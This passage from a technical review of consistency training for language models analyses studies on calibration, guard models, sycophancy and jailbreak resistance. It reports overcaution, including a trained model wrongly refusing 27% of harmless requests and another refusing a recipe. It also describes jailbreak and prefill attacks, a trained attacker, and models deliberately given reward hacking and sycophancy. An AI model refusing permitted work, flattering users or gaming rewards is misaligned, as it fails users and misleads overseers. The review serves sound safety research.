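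All of these losses also come from keeping the old threshold. When Shihab and colleagues refitted it for each task after every update, using 200 labelled examples per task, the average coverage loss fell from 20.6 points to about 1.5. Refitting a temperature for each task was less effective. On the hardest sequence with Llama-3 8B, it reduced the loss from 33.1 points to 11.4, while a new threshold reduced it to 1.8. But restored coverage doesn't show that the model is as informative as before. A set that lists every option always contains the right answer, so a lower threshold can reach 90% coverage by letting more answers into each set.

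Sumit and colleagues originally set out to test whether calibration degrades before accuracy under self-training. They wrote the test into their code in advance, with a minimum change of 0.02 in raw calibration. One of the three seeds supported the hypothesis. The other two were inconclusive because the change was too small. Accuracy did not degrade in any run.

This result doesn't confirm the hypothesis, but it isn't much evidence against it. Raw calibration could hardly get worse in a model that started at 96% confidence, and the measure that did detect overconfidence, drift from a calibrated start, wasn't part of the planned test. Because accuracy didn't fall, the loop also couldn't show how much warning a developer would get. A run that continued until accuracy fell, with drift as the planned measure, could settle the question for self-training. Until then, developers should check calibration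 and accuracy separately in every round, rather than rely on one to worsen before the other.

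## When consistency training has improved calibration

Self-training can make a calibrated model overconfident, but three other label-free methods have lowered expected calibration error (ECE), sometimes by a lot. Two of them had mixed effects, which depended partly on whether the model started out overconfident or underconfident. The third trained the model's stated confidence towards a target that preserved the model's uncertainty.

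### Guard models and paraphrases

A guard model estimates the probability that a response is safe. This score can depend heavily on wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but another refusal at 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

To fix this, the researchers had a small language model paraphrase responses and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then trained each guard model to move its scores for all versions of a response towards one target, without human labels.

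The targets tested were the mean, the median and a new "skew-aware" target, which depends on whether the scores, converted to log-odds, have a long tail on one side. If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile, and if a few are unusually low, it is the 75th. For a roughly symmetric set it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe". For example, if five versions score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, the mean is 0.49 and the median is 0.30. The tail is on the high side, so the skew-aware target is 0.25.

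The table gives the ECE on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Before training | Mean target | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.229 | 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.444 | 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.464 | 0.444 |

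The researchers report reductions of up to 40%, although the largest in their tables is about 35%. ECE rose for both Granite models, which were already well calibrated, and nearly doubled for the smaller one.

The average ECE fell only with the skew-aware target, to 0.242. It stayed at 0.273 with the mean and rose to 0.287 with the median. All three targets pull the scores together, so all three should have helped if agreement itself improved calibration. The mean often produced the most consistent labels, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. (The guarantee for averaging covers exact corrections, not fine-tuning.) The skew-aware target may have helped simply because it pushes scores towards "unsafe". That would improve any guard model that passes too many harmful responses, whether or not its scores agreed across paraphrases. The study has no control that shifts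 the scores without making them agree.

Fitting a temperature before and after training could show whether training improved anything besides the overall level of confidence. For the original LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models, the fitted temperature stopped at its upper limit of 5, so the correction was probably incomplete and the comparison is not very informative. The Granite models didn't have this problem, but their results conflict. With a fitted temperature, training lowered ECE from 0.087 to 0.045 for the larger model and raised it from 0.056 to 0.073 for the smaller one. Both needed temperatures below 1 after training, which means they had become underconfident. The study doesn't report AUROC.

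The researchers also describe the reverse effect, that temperature scaling makes a guard model more consistent. This is mostly an artefact of how they grouped the responses. They explain in the appendix that a single temperature never moves a score across 0.5, so the same paraphrases change the label before and after scaling. But they counted label flips separately for scores below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75. A temperature of 5 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.64, so the middle group gains many responses whose labels rarely flip. For the smaller ShieldGemma model, the flip rate in that group fell from 51% to 3%, even though scaling changed no labels.

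The improvement in consistency carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips became rarer for all six models among responses they confidently scored as unsafe. Among responses confidently scored as safe, flips became more common for three models, including the larger Granite model, where they rose from 19% to 27%.

Some of the training paraphrases probably weren't paraphrases. The same small model wrote and judged them. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were ones people had rated near-equivalent. A strict confidence cut-off raised this to 83%.

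Training for agreement to improve calibration predates the language models discussed here. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2020) trained image classifiers on labelled images, with an added penalty when predictions differed between an image and two altered copies. This improved calibration on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The labels tied the predictions to correct answers, but most consistency training of language models has no such labels. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues later found, in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (2021), that averaging several classifiers and training on softened labels each reduce overconfidence, but that combining them can make predictions underconfident.

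### Rewarding a model for being confident

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning from self-feedback can improve calibration, even though it rewards confident answers and so might seem likely to cause overconfidence.

For each question, the starting model writes ten responses, one from each of its ten most likely first tokens. A response's confidence score is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. For a one-token answer, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a score of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. The method then treats the response with the higher score in each pair of responses as the preferred one.

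The researchers used these preferences in two ways. In the first, they trained a reward model to predict which response was preferred, then trained the language model to earn high scores from it using PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the second, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and raises the probability of preferred responses relative to the others.

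| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after PPO | ECE after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |

PPO lowered ECE in four of the six comparisons. The largest drop, for Gemma on ARC Easy, is what sharpening would produce. Gemma answered 97% of these questions correctly, so even complete confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.03. Its starting ECE of 0.161 therefore means it was underconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 81% to 87%. Making it more confident was the right correction, although van Niekerk and colleagues describe the starting model as well calibrated.

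Rising accuracy can explain other improvements. Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its ECE fell by 5.5 points, which could have happened without any change in its confidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's error rate fell from 46.3% to 41.4%, but its ECE fell only from 42.9% to 41.9%. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, so these figures suggest that Qwen's confidence rose from about 96% to nearly 100%, and that its ECE fell because accuracy rose slightly more.

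DPO used the same preferences but raised ECE in five of the six comparisons. One possible reason is that DPO directly raises the probability of the confident response. PPO uses a reward model that scores the whole response, and this one also rewarded intermediate reasoning steps. A model could earn a higher reward by reasoning better, as well as by becoming more confident in its answer. The study doesn't test this explanation or report AUROC.

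### Training stated confidence on agreement

Test-time calibration learning gives the model a separate target for the confidence that it states in words. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, sample 32 responses to each question and reward those that match the majority answer. Each response also ends with a stated confidence $c$, which earns

$$r_{\text{conf}} = -(c-q)^2$$

where $q$ is the share of the responses that gave the same answer. If 20 of the 32 responses say 14 and eight say 12, a response that says 14 should state 0.625 and one that says 12 should state 0.25. The first reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the second affects only the confidence tokens.

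The majority-vote reward makes the model more consistent, which would raise the shares and, with them, the confidence targets. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues store the shares from the starting model and update them slowly. After each pass through the questions, the stored shares keep 99% of their old value and take 1% from the new responses. At the end of a ten-pass run, more than 90% of the target still comes from the starting model. At the end of the 40-pass runs on the smallest test sets, about two-thirds does. The targets are therefore nearly fixed, and the procedure resembles one long round more than many separate ones.

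Three of their results show what the method can and can't do. "Label-calibrated" means the researchers had first used correct answers to other mathematics problems to train the model to state accurate confidence.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 20% → 28% | 95% → 33% | 0.739 → 0.065 | 0.652 → 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 37% → 50% | 86% → 17% | 0.451 → 0.335 | 0.522 → 0.639 |
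| Label-calibrated Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 35% → 45% | 44% → 43% | 0.100 → 0.074 | 0.936 → 0.907 |

Qwen3-4B was so overconfident that almost anything that lowered its confidence would have improved ECE. But AUROC also rose, which a uniform drop in confidence wouldn't cause. It rose for every model that hadn't had calibration training, on every test where it could be calculated. Among these label-free methods, this is the best evidence that a model's confidence became more informative.

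Llama's ECE on TriviaQA fell, but its confidence went from 49 points above its accuracy to 33 points below it. The model also ended up underconfident on two of the other three factual tests.

The label-calibrated model is a harder test because it had little overconfidence to remove. ECE fell on all five mathematics sets, but AUROC fell slightly on three of them. Each of those three sets has only 30 questions, so small changes could easily be noise.

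Zhang and colleagues also tried using the majority vote as the confidence target, which trained the model to state 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B then had an ECE of 0.595, compared with 0.065 when the target was the share of responses that gave the same answer. Accuracy was similar, at 27% and 28%, so the confidence target probably explains most of the difference in ECE. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the ECE was 0.836 with the majority-vote target and 0.155 with the share of responses.

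The method's confidence objective provably differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average gap between an answer's share of the responses and its real probability of being correct. This bound is only informative if $\epsilon$ is small. An average gap of 0.3 allows a difference of 0.6 in an objective that ranges from 0 to 1. If the model gives the same wrong answer 31 times out of 32, the method trains it to state 97% confidence in that answer. Measuring $\epsilon$ would require the labels that the method is meant to do without.

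These results have two other limits. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same questions, though without labels in training, so the results don't show that its confidence would be accurate on new questions. They also measured only stated confidence, so agreement among samples could have come to overstate accuracy even as the calibration of stated confidence improved.

### Separating consistency from the training algorithm

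DPO and PPO had different effects when trained on the same preferences, so some of the harm blamed on consistency may come from the training algorithm. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three algorithms on Qwen3-4B using training data from the same seven tasks. All three used correct labels instead of consistency. For the mathematics and trivia questions, supervised fine-tuning used only correct responses from the model itself. GRPO rewarded correct answers, and DPO trained the model to prefer correct responses to incorrect or empty ones.

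| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly best for calibration, but expected calibration error fell under all three methods, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues therefore overstate when they say that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. The starting model had already gone through GRPO training and was very overconfident, so the experiment mainly shows that more reward-based training didn't fix its overconfidence.

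The damage is clearer when the answers are sorted by confidence. The researchers divided the GRPO model's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, into ten equal groups this way. Average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, while accuracy in those nine ranged from 72% to 99%, so a confidence threshold would do little to help a developer separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. In a separate experiment, models looked up documents whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, but after supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

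Supervised fine-tuning has this advantage because its usual loss, the negative log-probability of the label, is a proper scoring rule, while a reward for correct answers pushes the model towards certainty. But the advantage depends on the labels, and supervised fine-tuning on majority-vote pseudo-labels also pushes the model towards certainty. Xie and colleagues' results therefore support using supervised fine-tuning to repair confidence when correct answers are available, but they don't show that switching to it would make consistency training safe.

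Preference training can cause overconfidence even when people supply the preferences. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this to preference collapse, in which a model learns to favour one response almost exclusively, even when people's preferences are divided. This tendency then carries over to questions with right and wrong answers. The results of van Niekerk and colleagues fit this account. When they trained with a reward model based on human preferences, ECE rose in all four comparisons, for example from 0.074 to 0.127 for Gemma on MultiArith.

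Reinforcement learning isn't always the culprit, though. Zhang and colleagues also used it, but they rewarded stated confidence with a proper scoring rule.

### When improvement is plausible

Consistency training can improve calibration by raising an underconfident model's confidence with a reward for confidence, or by lowering an overconfident model's confidence with a suitable target. Either method can harm a model that is already calibrated, as the skew-aware target did with the Granite models. A developer who knows only that ECE fell in someone else's experiment can't tell whether the same training will raise or lower their own model's confidence.

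To improve discrimination, consistency training needs a target that indicates which questions deserve less confidence. The share of responses that give each answer can provide this information, but a majority vote discards most of it. Agreement among responses must also correlate with accuracy on the questions used, which can only be checked against labelled answers.

The effect of repeating consistency training has been tested least. The guard models trained on targets produced by the current model for each batch, but training stopped after four passes, and the reported results compare only the start and the end. Van Niekerk and colleagues collected preferences once, from the starting model. They suggest repeating the procedure with the improved model, but warn that an unconstrained loop could produce "highly confident but unaligned or sycophantic reasoning paths". Zhang and colleagues barely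 updated their targets, which prevented much of the feedback from the model's own changes into its training. A developer who regenerates the targets from the latest model in every round loses that protection and can't assume that a gain from the first round will last.

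## Testing the model on inputs unlike its training data

Zhang and colleagues tested stated confidence only on their training questions, but most developers need the effect to carry over to new inputs. Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore the cue "I like answer A". The training may carry over to a new wording of the cue, such as "My gut says A", or to a new kind of cue, such as a list of worked examples whose answers are all A. It may also change how the model does unrelated tasks, such as writing code, where the developer usually wants no change. Papers often call all three of these effects generalisation, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

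### Training on one pair of prompts

The earlier example pairs the clean prompt "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4" with a wrapped version that begins "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

BCT stores the untrained model's response to the clean prompt, $y$, which should be B, and makes that response more likely after the wrapped prompt. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write the loss as

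$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{x} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ runs over the wrapped versions of the prompt. If the model gives the stored response a probability of 20% after the wrapped prompt, the loss is 1.61. At 90% it is 0.11.

ACT instead matches the activations $h$ at each layer $l$ and each token $t$ of the prompts' shared ending, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{clean})\big\|^2\Big]$$

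where $\theta_0$ stands for the untrained weights. Here the shared ending is the whole question, because the cue comes before it. If the cue came last, the prompts would share only the few formatting tokens that close every prompt, and ACT would have less to work with.

Irpan and colleagues got the idea for ACT from an experiment that involved no training. They copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped prompt, and the share of questions on which it avoided the suggested wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. ACT reached only 64%. They had copied activations across the whole prompt, but they applied ACT only to the shared ending because training on every position proved unstable.

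BCT trains a model on its own stored responses because responses from an older model could pass on that model's weaknesses. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own responses, accuracy was 89.1%. Slightly outdated responses did much less harm. In the jailbreak experiments, MMLU accuracy was 84.9% after training on old responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 85.4% after training on fresh ones.

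### New questions and new kinds of cue

Irpan and colleagues trained models on three sets of questions and tested them on MMLU, so the test questions were new, but the prompts still included a user suggesting a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
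| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Accuracy on the plain questions changed by at most 2.5 points. The gains were large for the Gemma models and small for Gemini, where ACT's gain was within the margin of error.

The results were different for jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in something like a role-play to get past a model's refusals. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

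| Test | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm: attacks that succeeded | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| WildguardTest: attacks that succeeded | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also wrongly refused about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests that look like jailbreaks, up from about 2%. The training pairs contained only requests that the model should refuse, so training did not penalise it for refusing everything written in a jailbreak's style. The trade-off was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where BCT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 54.4% to 2.1% and lowered the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests answered by only three percentage points.

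The jailbreak tests used both attack styles that the models had trained on and styles that they hadn't. The results combine the two, so they can't show how much of the protection carries over to a new style.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested new kinds of cue more directly in the paper that introduced BCT, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They assembled nine cues that bias a model's reasoning, trained on one and found less biased reasoning on the other eight. This matters because a developer can't list every cue that users will supply. But the method needs a prompt without the cue, and for some biases no such prompt exists. For example, a model may favour whichever option comes first, and a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order.

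### Matching other parts of the network

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods that work like ACT but match different quantities inside the model. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how much attention the model pays to each earlier token. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches the values inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others.

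Five models were trained on 4,000 sycophancy prompts for one pass. The main measure, the biased reasoning rate, is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt contains a cue suggesting it than when it doesn't. The two middle columns give the average share of this bias that remained after training. The last column gives the sycophancy rate on a separate test from Anthropic, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

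| Training | Bias left on held-out prompts | Bias left on MMLU | Anthropic's sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 78% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | 80% |
| MLPCT | 19% | 10% | 84% |
| AttCT | 2% | 9% | 84% |

The three internal methods removed nearly all the influence of the trained cue but only a small part of the sycophancy on Anthropic's test. A developer who had tested only on MMLU would have thought the problem was solved. BCT's average on Anthropic's test is misleading because most of the improvement came from one model. Sycophancy fell from 92% to 46% in Gemma 3 27B, but by only one to five points in the other four models.

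BCT did much worse in Gautam and colleagues' experiments than in Irpan and colleagues'. Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on weights, whereas Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights themselves and tuned the learning rate for each method. Either difference could explain the gap, so I wouldn't rank BCT and ACT from one paper's results.

MMLU accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points for any model and method. (The paper reports general ability staying within 0.02% of the original, which presumably means 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two points.) One pass of this training therefore seems to do little damage to general knowledge. But MMLU is multiple choice, so it is weak evidence about tasks such as writing or following long instructions.

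### Transfer from one fault to another

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 27B to avoid one fault and tested it for others. In the frustration test, a user keeps rejecting the model's answers, and a judge scores the model's signs of distress from 0 to 10. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. Lower numbers are better in every column.

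| Trained against | Sycophancy left | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Frustration score | Extra compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against frustration raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues argue convincingly that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. They conclude that training against one fault also reduces another when both need the same correction, but worsens it when they need opposite corrections. Similarly, Africa and Mani found that, in deliberately misaligned models, methods that suppressed reward hacking increased sycophancy.

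The paper's main example of good transfer is harder to interpret. Training against jailbreaks cut sycophancy by more than half, but jailbreaks rose slightly, from 49% to 51%. The drop in sycophancy therefore can't have come from a learned resistance to jailbreaks. Something more general may have changed, such as how closely the model follows its context. Training a control model on the same number of ordinary prompts and testing it for the same faults could help to settle this.

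Prefill attacks also show why the choice of what to match can matter more than the amount of training. In these models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations over the prompt are the same with or without a prefill. Methods that match activations over the prompt therefore start with a loss of zero, and training doesn't change the model. BCT, which compares outputs after the prefill, eliminated the attack's effect. Gautam and colleagues recommend matching internal states when a removable piece of the prompt causes the fault, and outputs when the fault develops during the response.

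### Stored responses and on-policy training

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained on stored responses, as in BCT, tend to memorise the surface forms of their training data and therefore generalise poorly. The paper proposes on-policy consistency training (OPCT), in which the model learns from responses it writes during training.

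A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the teacher. At each step, the model being trained responds to the wrapped prompt $\tilde{x}$. The teacher reads the clean prompt $x$ and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same response. For each token $y_t$, the training signal is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose the model answers "A" to the wrapped arithmetic question with probability 0.8, while the teacher gives "A" only 0.05. The signal is ln 16, or 2.77, and training makes "A" less likely.

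This method could help calibration in two ways. The teacher is fixed, so the targets can't drift along with the model as they can in majority voting. The average training signal also reaches zero only when the model's distribution matches the teacher's, so if the teacher is split 60/40, the model is trained towards the same split. In the BCT runs on sycophancy, by contrast, the model trained on only the most likely response to each question. Han and colleagues compared safety and accuracy but not calibration, so the calibration benefit is still theoretical.

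Before training, the three models chose the wrong answer the user suggested an average of 15.4% of the time on new questions with 60 wordings of the suggestion. This fell to 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT.

BCT and OPCT worked about equally well against jailbreaks when new requests used the same style of attack as in training, with attacks succeeding at most 4% of the time. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and gave each attacker up to 40 attempts at each harmful request.

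| Model | Measure | Before training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Trained attacker succeeded | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained attacker succeeded | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Trained attacker succeeded | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 accuracy | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 accuracy | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 accuracy | 91% | 7% | 88% |

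The Qwen results are what one would expect if BCT had taught the models to recognise a style of attack. BCT defended gpt-oss-20b perfectly, but this means little because that model could no longer do mathematics. OPCT also did harm, lowering Qwen3-8B's score by 22 points on MATH-500 and 19 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

I don't think Han and colleagues' comparison of BCT with OPCT shows that stored responses cause memorisation. In the jailbreak runs, BCT used a learning rate ten times higher than OPCT and one stored response per prompt, while OPCT sampled between three and eight new ones each time. BCT also made five to nine passes over about 100 prompts. Irpan and colleagues made one pass over at least 830 pairs, and their tables imply a drop of at most about five points on MMLU. Too many passes at too high a learning rate could produce everything Han and colleagues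 attribute to stored responses. A fairer test would match the learning rates, give BCT several sampled responses per prompt, and measure memorisation directly by comparing the model's loss on its exact training prompts with its loss on paraphrases of them.

### Agreement between answering and checking

Consistency training can also carry over to new tasks when it rewards agreement between two tasks. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report that in 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False?". They had a model answer questions and then judge its own answers, kept the cases where the answer and the judgement agreed, and fine-tuned the model on both. To keep the model from always answering "True", they randomly asked for wrong answers or shuffled the options.

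The main result is that agreement in Alpaca-30B, an early open model, rose from 60% to 93%. Part of this increase came from better prompts, but agreement still rose from 65% to 94% over three rounds when the prompts were the same before and after. In each round, the latest model generated the data, but training restarted from the original weights. The table shows averages over six tasks, from arithmetic to rewriting text in a given style.

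| Round | Agreement | Accuracy or quality of answers | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| 1 | 86% | 76% | 87% |
| 2 | 93% | 77% | 88% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% | 88% |

Accuracy rose too, but nearly all of the gain came in the first round. In the third round, answer quality fell on four of the six tasks. The worst case was a puzzle in which the model must change one number in an equation to reach a new total. Accuracy there dropped from 63% to 48%, while agreement stayed at 97%.

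The first-round gains depended on whether answers in agreeing pairs were more accurate than answers overall. On arithmetic, 83% of the answers in agreeing pairs were right, compared with 66% of all answers, and training improved accuracy. On trivia, answers in agreeing pairs were barely more accurate than answers overall, and training raised accuracy only from 66.3% to 67.5%. A developer can make this comparison on a small labelled sample before training.

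Agreement also rose on unfamiliar inputs, from 71% to 86% on a new set of trivia questions, from 66% to 87% on new writing styles and from 75% to 90% on new categories of harmful question. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better answers. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller Alpaca-7B on rewriting text, its agreement rose from 61% to 82% while the quality of its rewrites fell slightly.

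Agreement therefore seems to transfer more easily than accuracy, though there are exceptions. For example, He and colleagues' models improved on new problems after training on wrongly labelled ones. Agreement doesn't always transfer, since some guard models became less consistent on unseen writing styles.

### Ignoring a cue that matters

All these tests reward a model for ignoring something, so a model can pass them by ignoring too much, as Irpan and colleagues warn. Detecting this requires a test with a cue that should change the answer.

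Take a question about the usual first choice of antibiotic for a strep throat, with penicillin as option A and azithromycin as option B. The usual answer is A. Now add one of two sentences to the prompt:

- "I think the answer is B."
- "The patient once had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin."

Suppose a test adds one of two sentences to a question whose answer is otherwise A, either a user's opinion favouring B or an allergy that makes B the right answer. The sentences are about the same length and appear in the same place. A good model should still answer A after the opinion but switch to B after the allergy. A model that ignores everything around the question would answer A both times, getting a perfect score on a sycophancy test but giving dangerous advice to the user with the allergy. Developers should therefore report the rates of correct answers for the two cases separately,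 because averaging them can hide this failure.

In Gautam and colleagues' experiments on personas, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model given 32 biographical facts about a harmless figure such as Marie Curie took on that identity 97% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler, it never took on any identity, harmless or harmful. They count this as a success because the model's answers to ethical questions stayed good, but a teacher who wanted the model to play Curie for a class might find that it no longer could. MLPCT did more damage, lowering the average score on the ethical questions from 90 to 60 out of 100 for harmless figures. The model scored exactly 60 for each of the 20 harmless figures, which suggests that it gave nearly the same answers whoever the facts described.

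In the sycophancy training used by Irpan and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, the user always suggests a wrong answer, so a model could also learn the subtler shortcut of never picking what the user suggests. The results for ACT count against this. Gemma 3 27B gets about 26% of MMLU questions wrong, so without any cue it picks a given wrong option roughly 9% of the time. If it had learned never to pick the suggested answer, its biased reasoning rate would be about −0.09, but it was −0.008. Developers can test for the shortcut more simply by including some correct suggestions.

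Even an opinion can be useful evidence. Suppose a model gives A 60% and B 40%, and someone who is right 80% of the time on such questions says B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of B should rise to 73%. A model trained to ignore every opinion stays at 40%. This may be an acceptable tradeoff for resisting flattery, but it makes the model's confidence less accurate whenever its users know more than it does.

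Training can also teach a model to take relevant details into account. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the prompt for the model being trained contained only a request for a toddler's snack. On subjects absent from training, OPCT beat training on stored responses for two of three models and matched it for the third. In their published example, however, the trained model refused to give a recipe, although the teacher's instructions were to answer helpfully and not refuse.

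### What repeated self-distillation predicts

Self-distillation trains a new model on an earlier model's predictions. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gives the best-known theory of what happens when this is repeated. It studies regression, where a model is trained to predict numbers from noisy data, with a penalty for fitting complicated functions. Only the first round uses the original labels, and each later round fits the previous round's predictions.

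One can think of the fitted function as a sum of patterns, some strongly supported by the data and some weakly. In a simplified version with a fixed penalty $c$, each round multiplies a pattern of strength $d$ by

$$\frac{d}{d+c}$$

With $c = 1$, a pattern of strength 9 keeps 90% of its size in each round, and one of strength 1 keeps 50%. After three rounds, 73% of the strong pattern remains but only about 13% of the weak one. If the weak pattern was mostly noise, these early rounds have improved the model by acting as regularisation. After ten rounds, the weak pattern has almost vanished, but only 35% of the strong one is left, and the model underfits because it has lost much of what it had learned.

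Li and colleagues' model improved at first and then got worse over three rounds, as the theory predicts, but probably for a different reason. An underfitting model should fit its earlier answers less and less well, but their model's agreement kept rising as its answers got worse. Sumit and colleagues' self-training loop doesn't fit the theory either. In regression, repeated rounds shrink the predictions towards zero, but their model became more confident. A proper test would train a language model for many rounds on its full stored probabilities, without filtering or truncation, and track how well it still fits the original labels.

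A more practical risk of repeating BCT is that it could teach the model to refuse more widely. Irpan, Gautam, Han and their colleagues all took their targets from the starting model, and none repeated BCT with targets from the newly trained one. Gautam and colleagues tried running different consistency methods one after another and found no benefit. After one round of BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly refused 27% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. If some of those refusals spread to clean prompts, a second round would use them as targets. To prevent this, a developer can keep generating the clean responses with the original model or recheck every new target before training on it.

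## Checking for reward hacking, sycophancy and other faults after training

The original model is a safe source of training targets only if it behaves well. If it already flatters users or cheats on tests, its responses contain that fault, and consistency training could make the fault more common. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by deliberately giving models a fault and then training them for consistency. They conclude that consistency training generally suppresses reward hacking and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples) but amplifies sycophancy. Their appendices support a more qualified conclusion.

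### Three phases and four faults

In the first phase, they fine-tuned a model on examples of one fault to produce a model organism. The organism then answered 500 new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into training labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the organism on those labels and measured the fault again.

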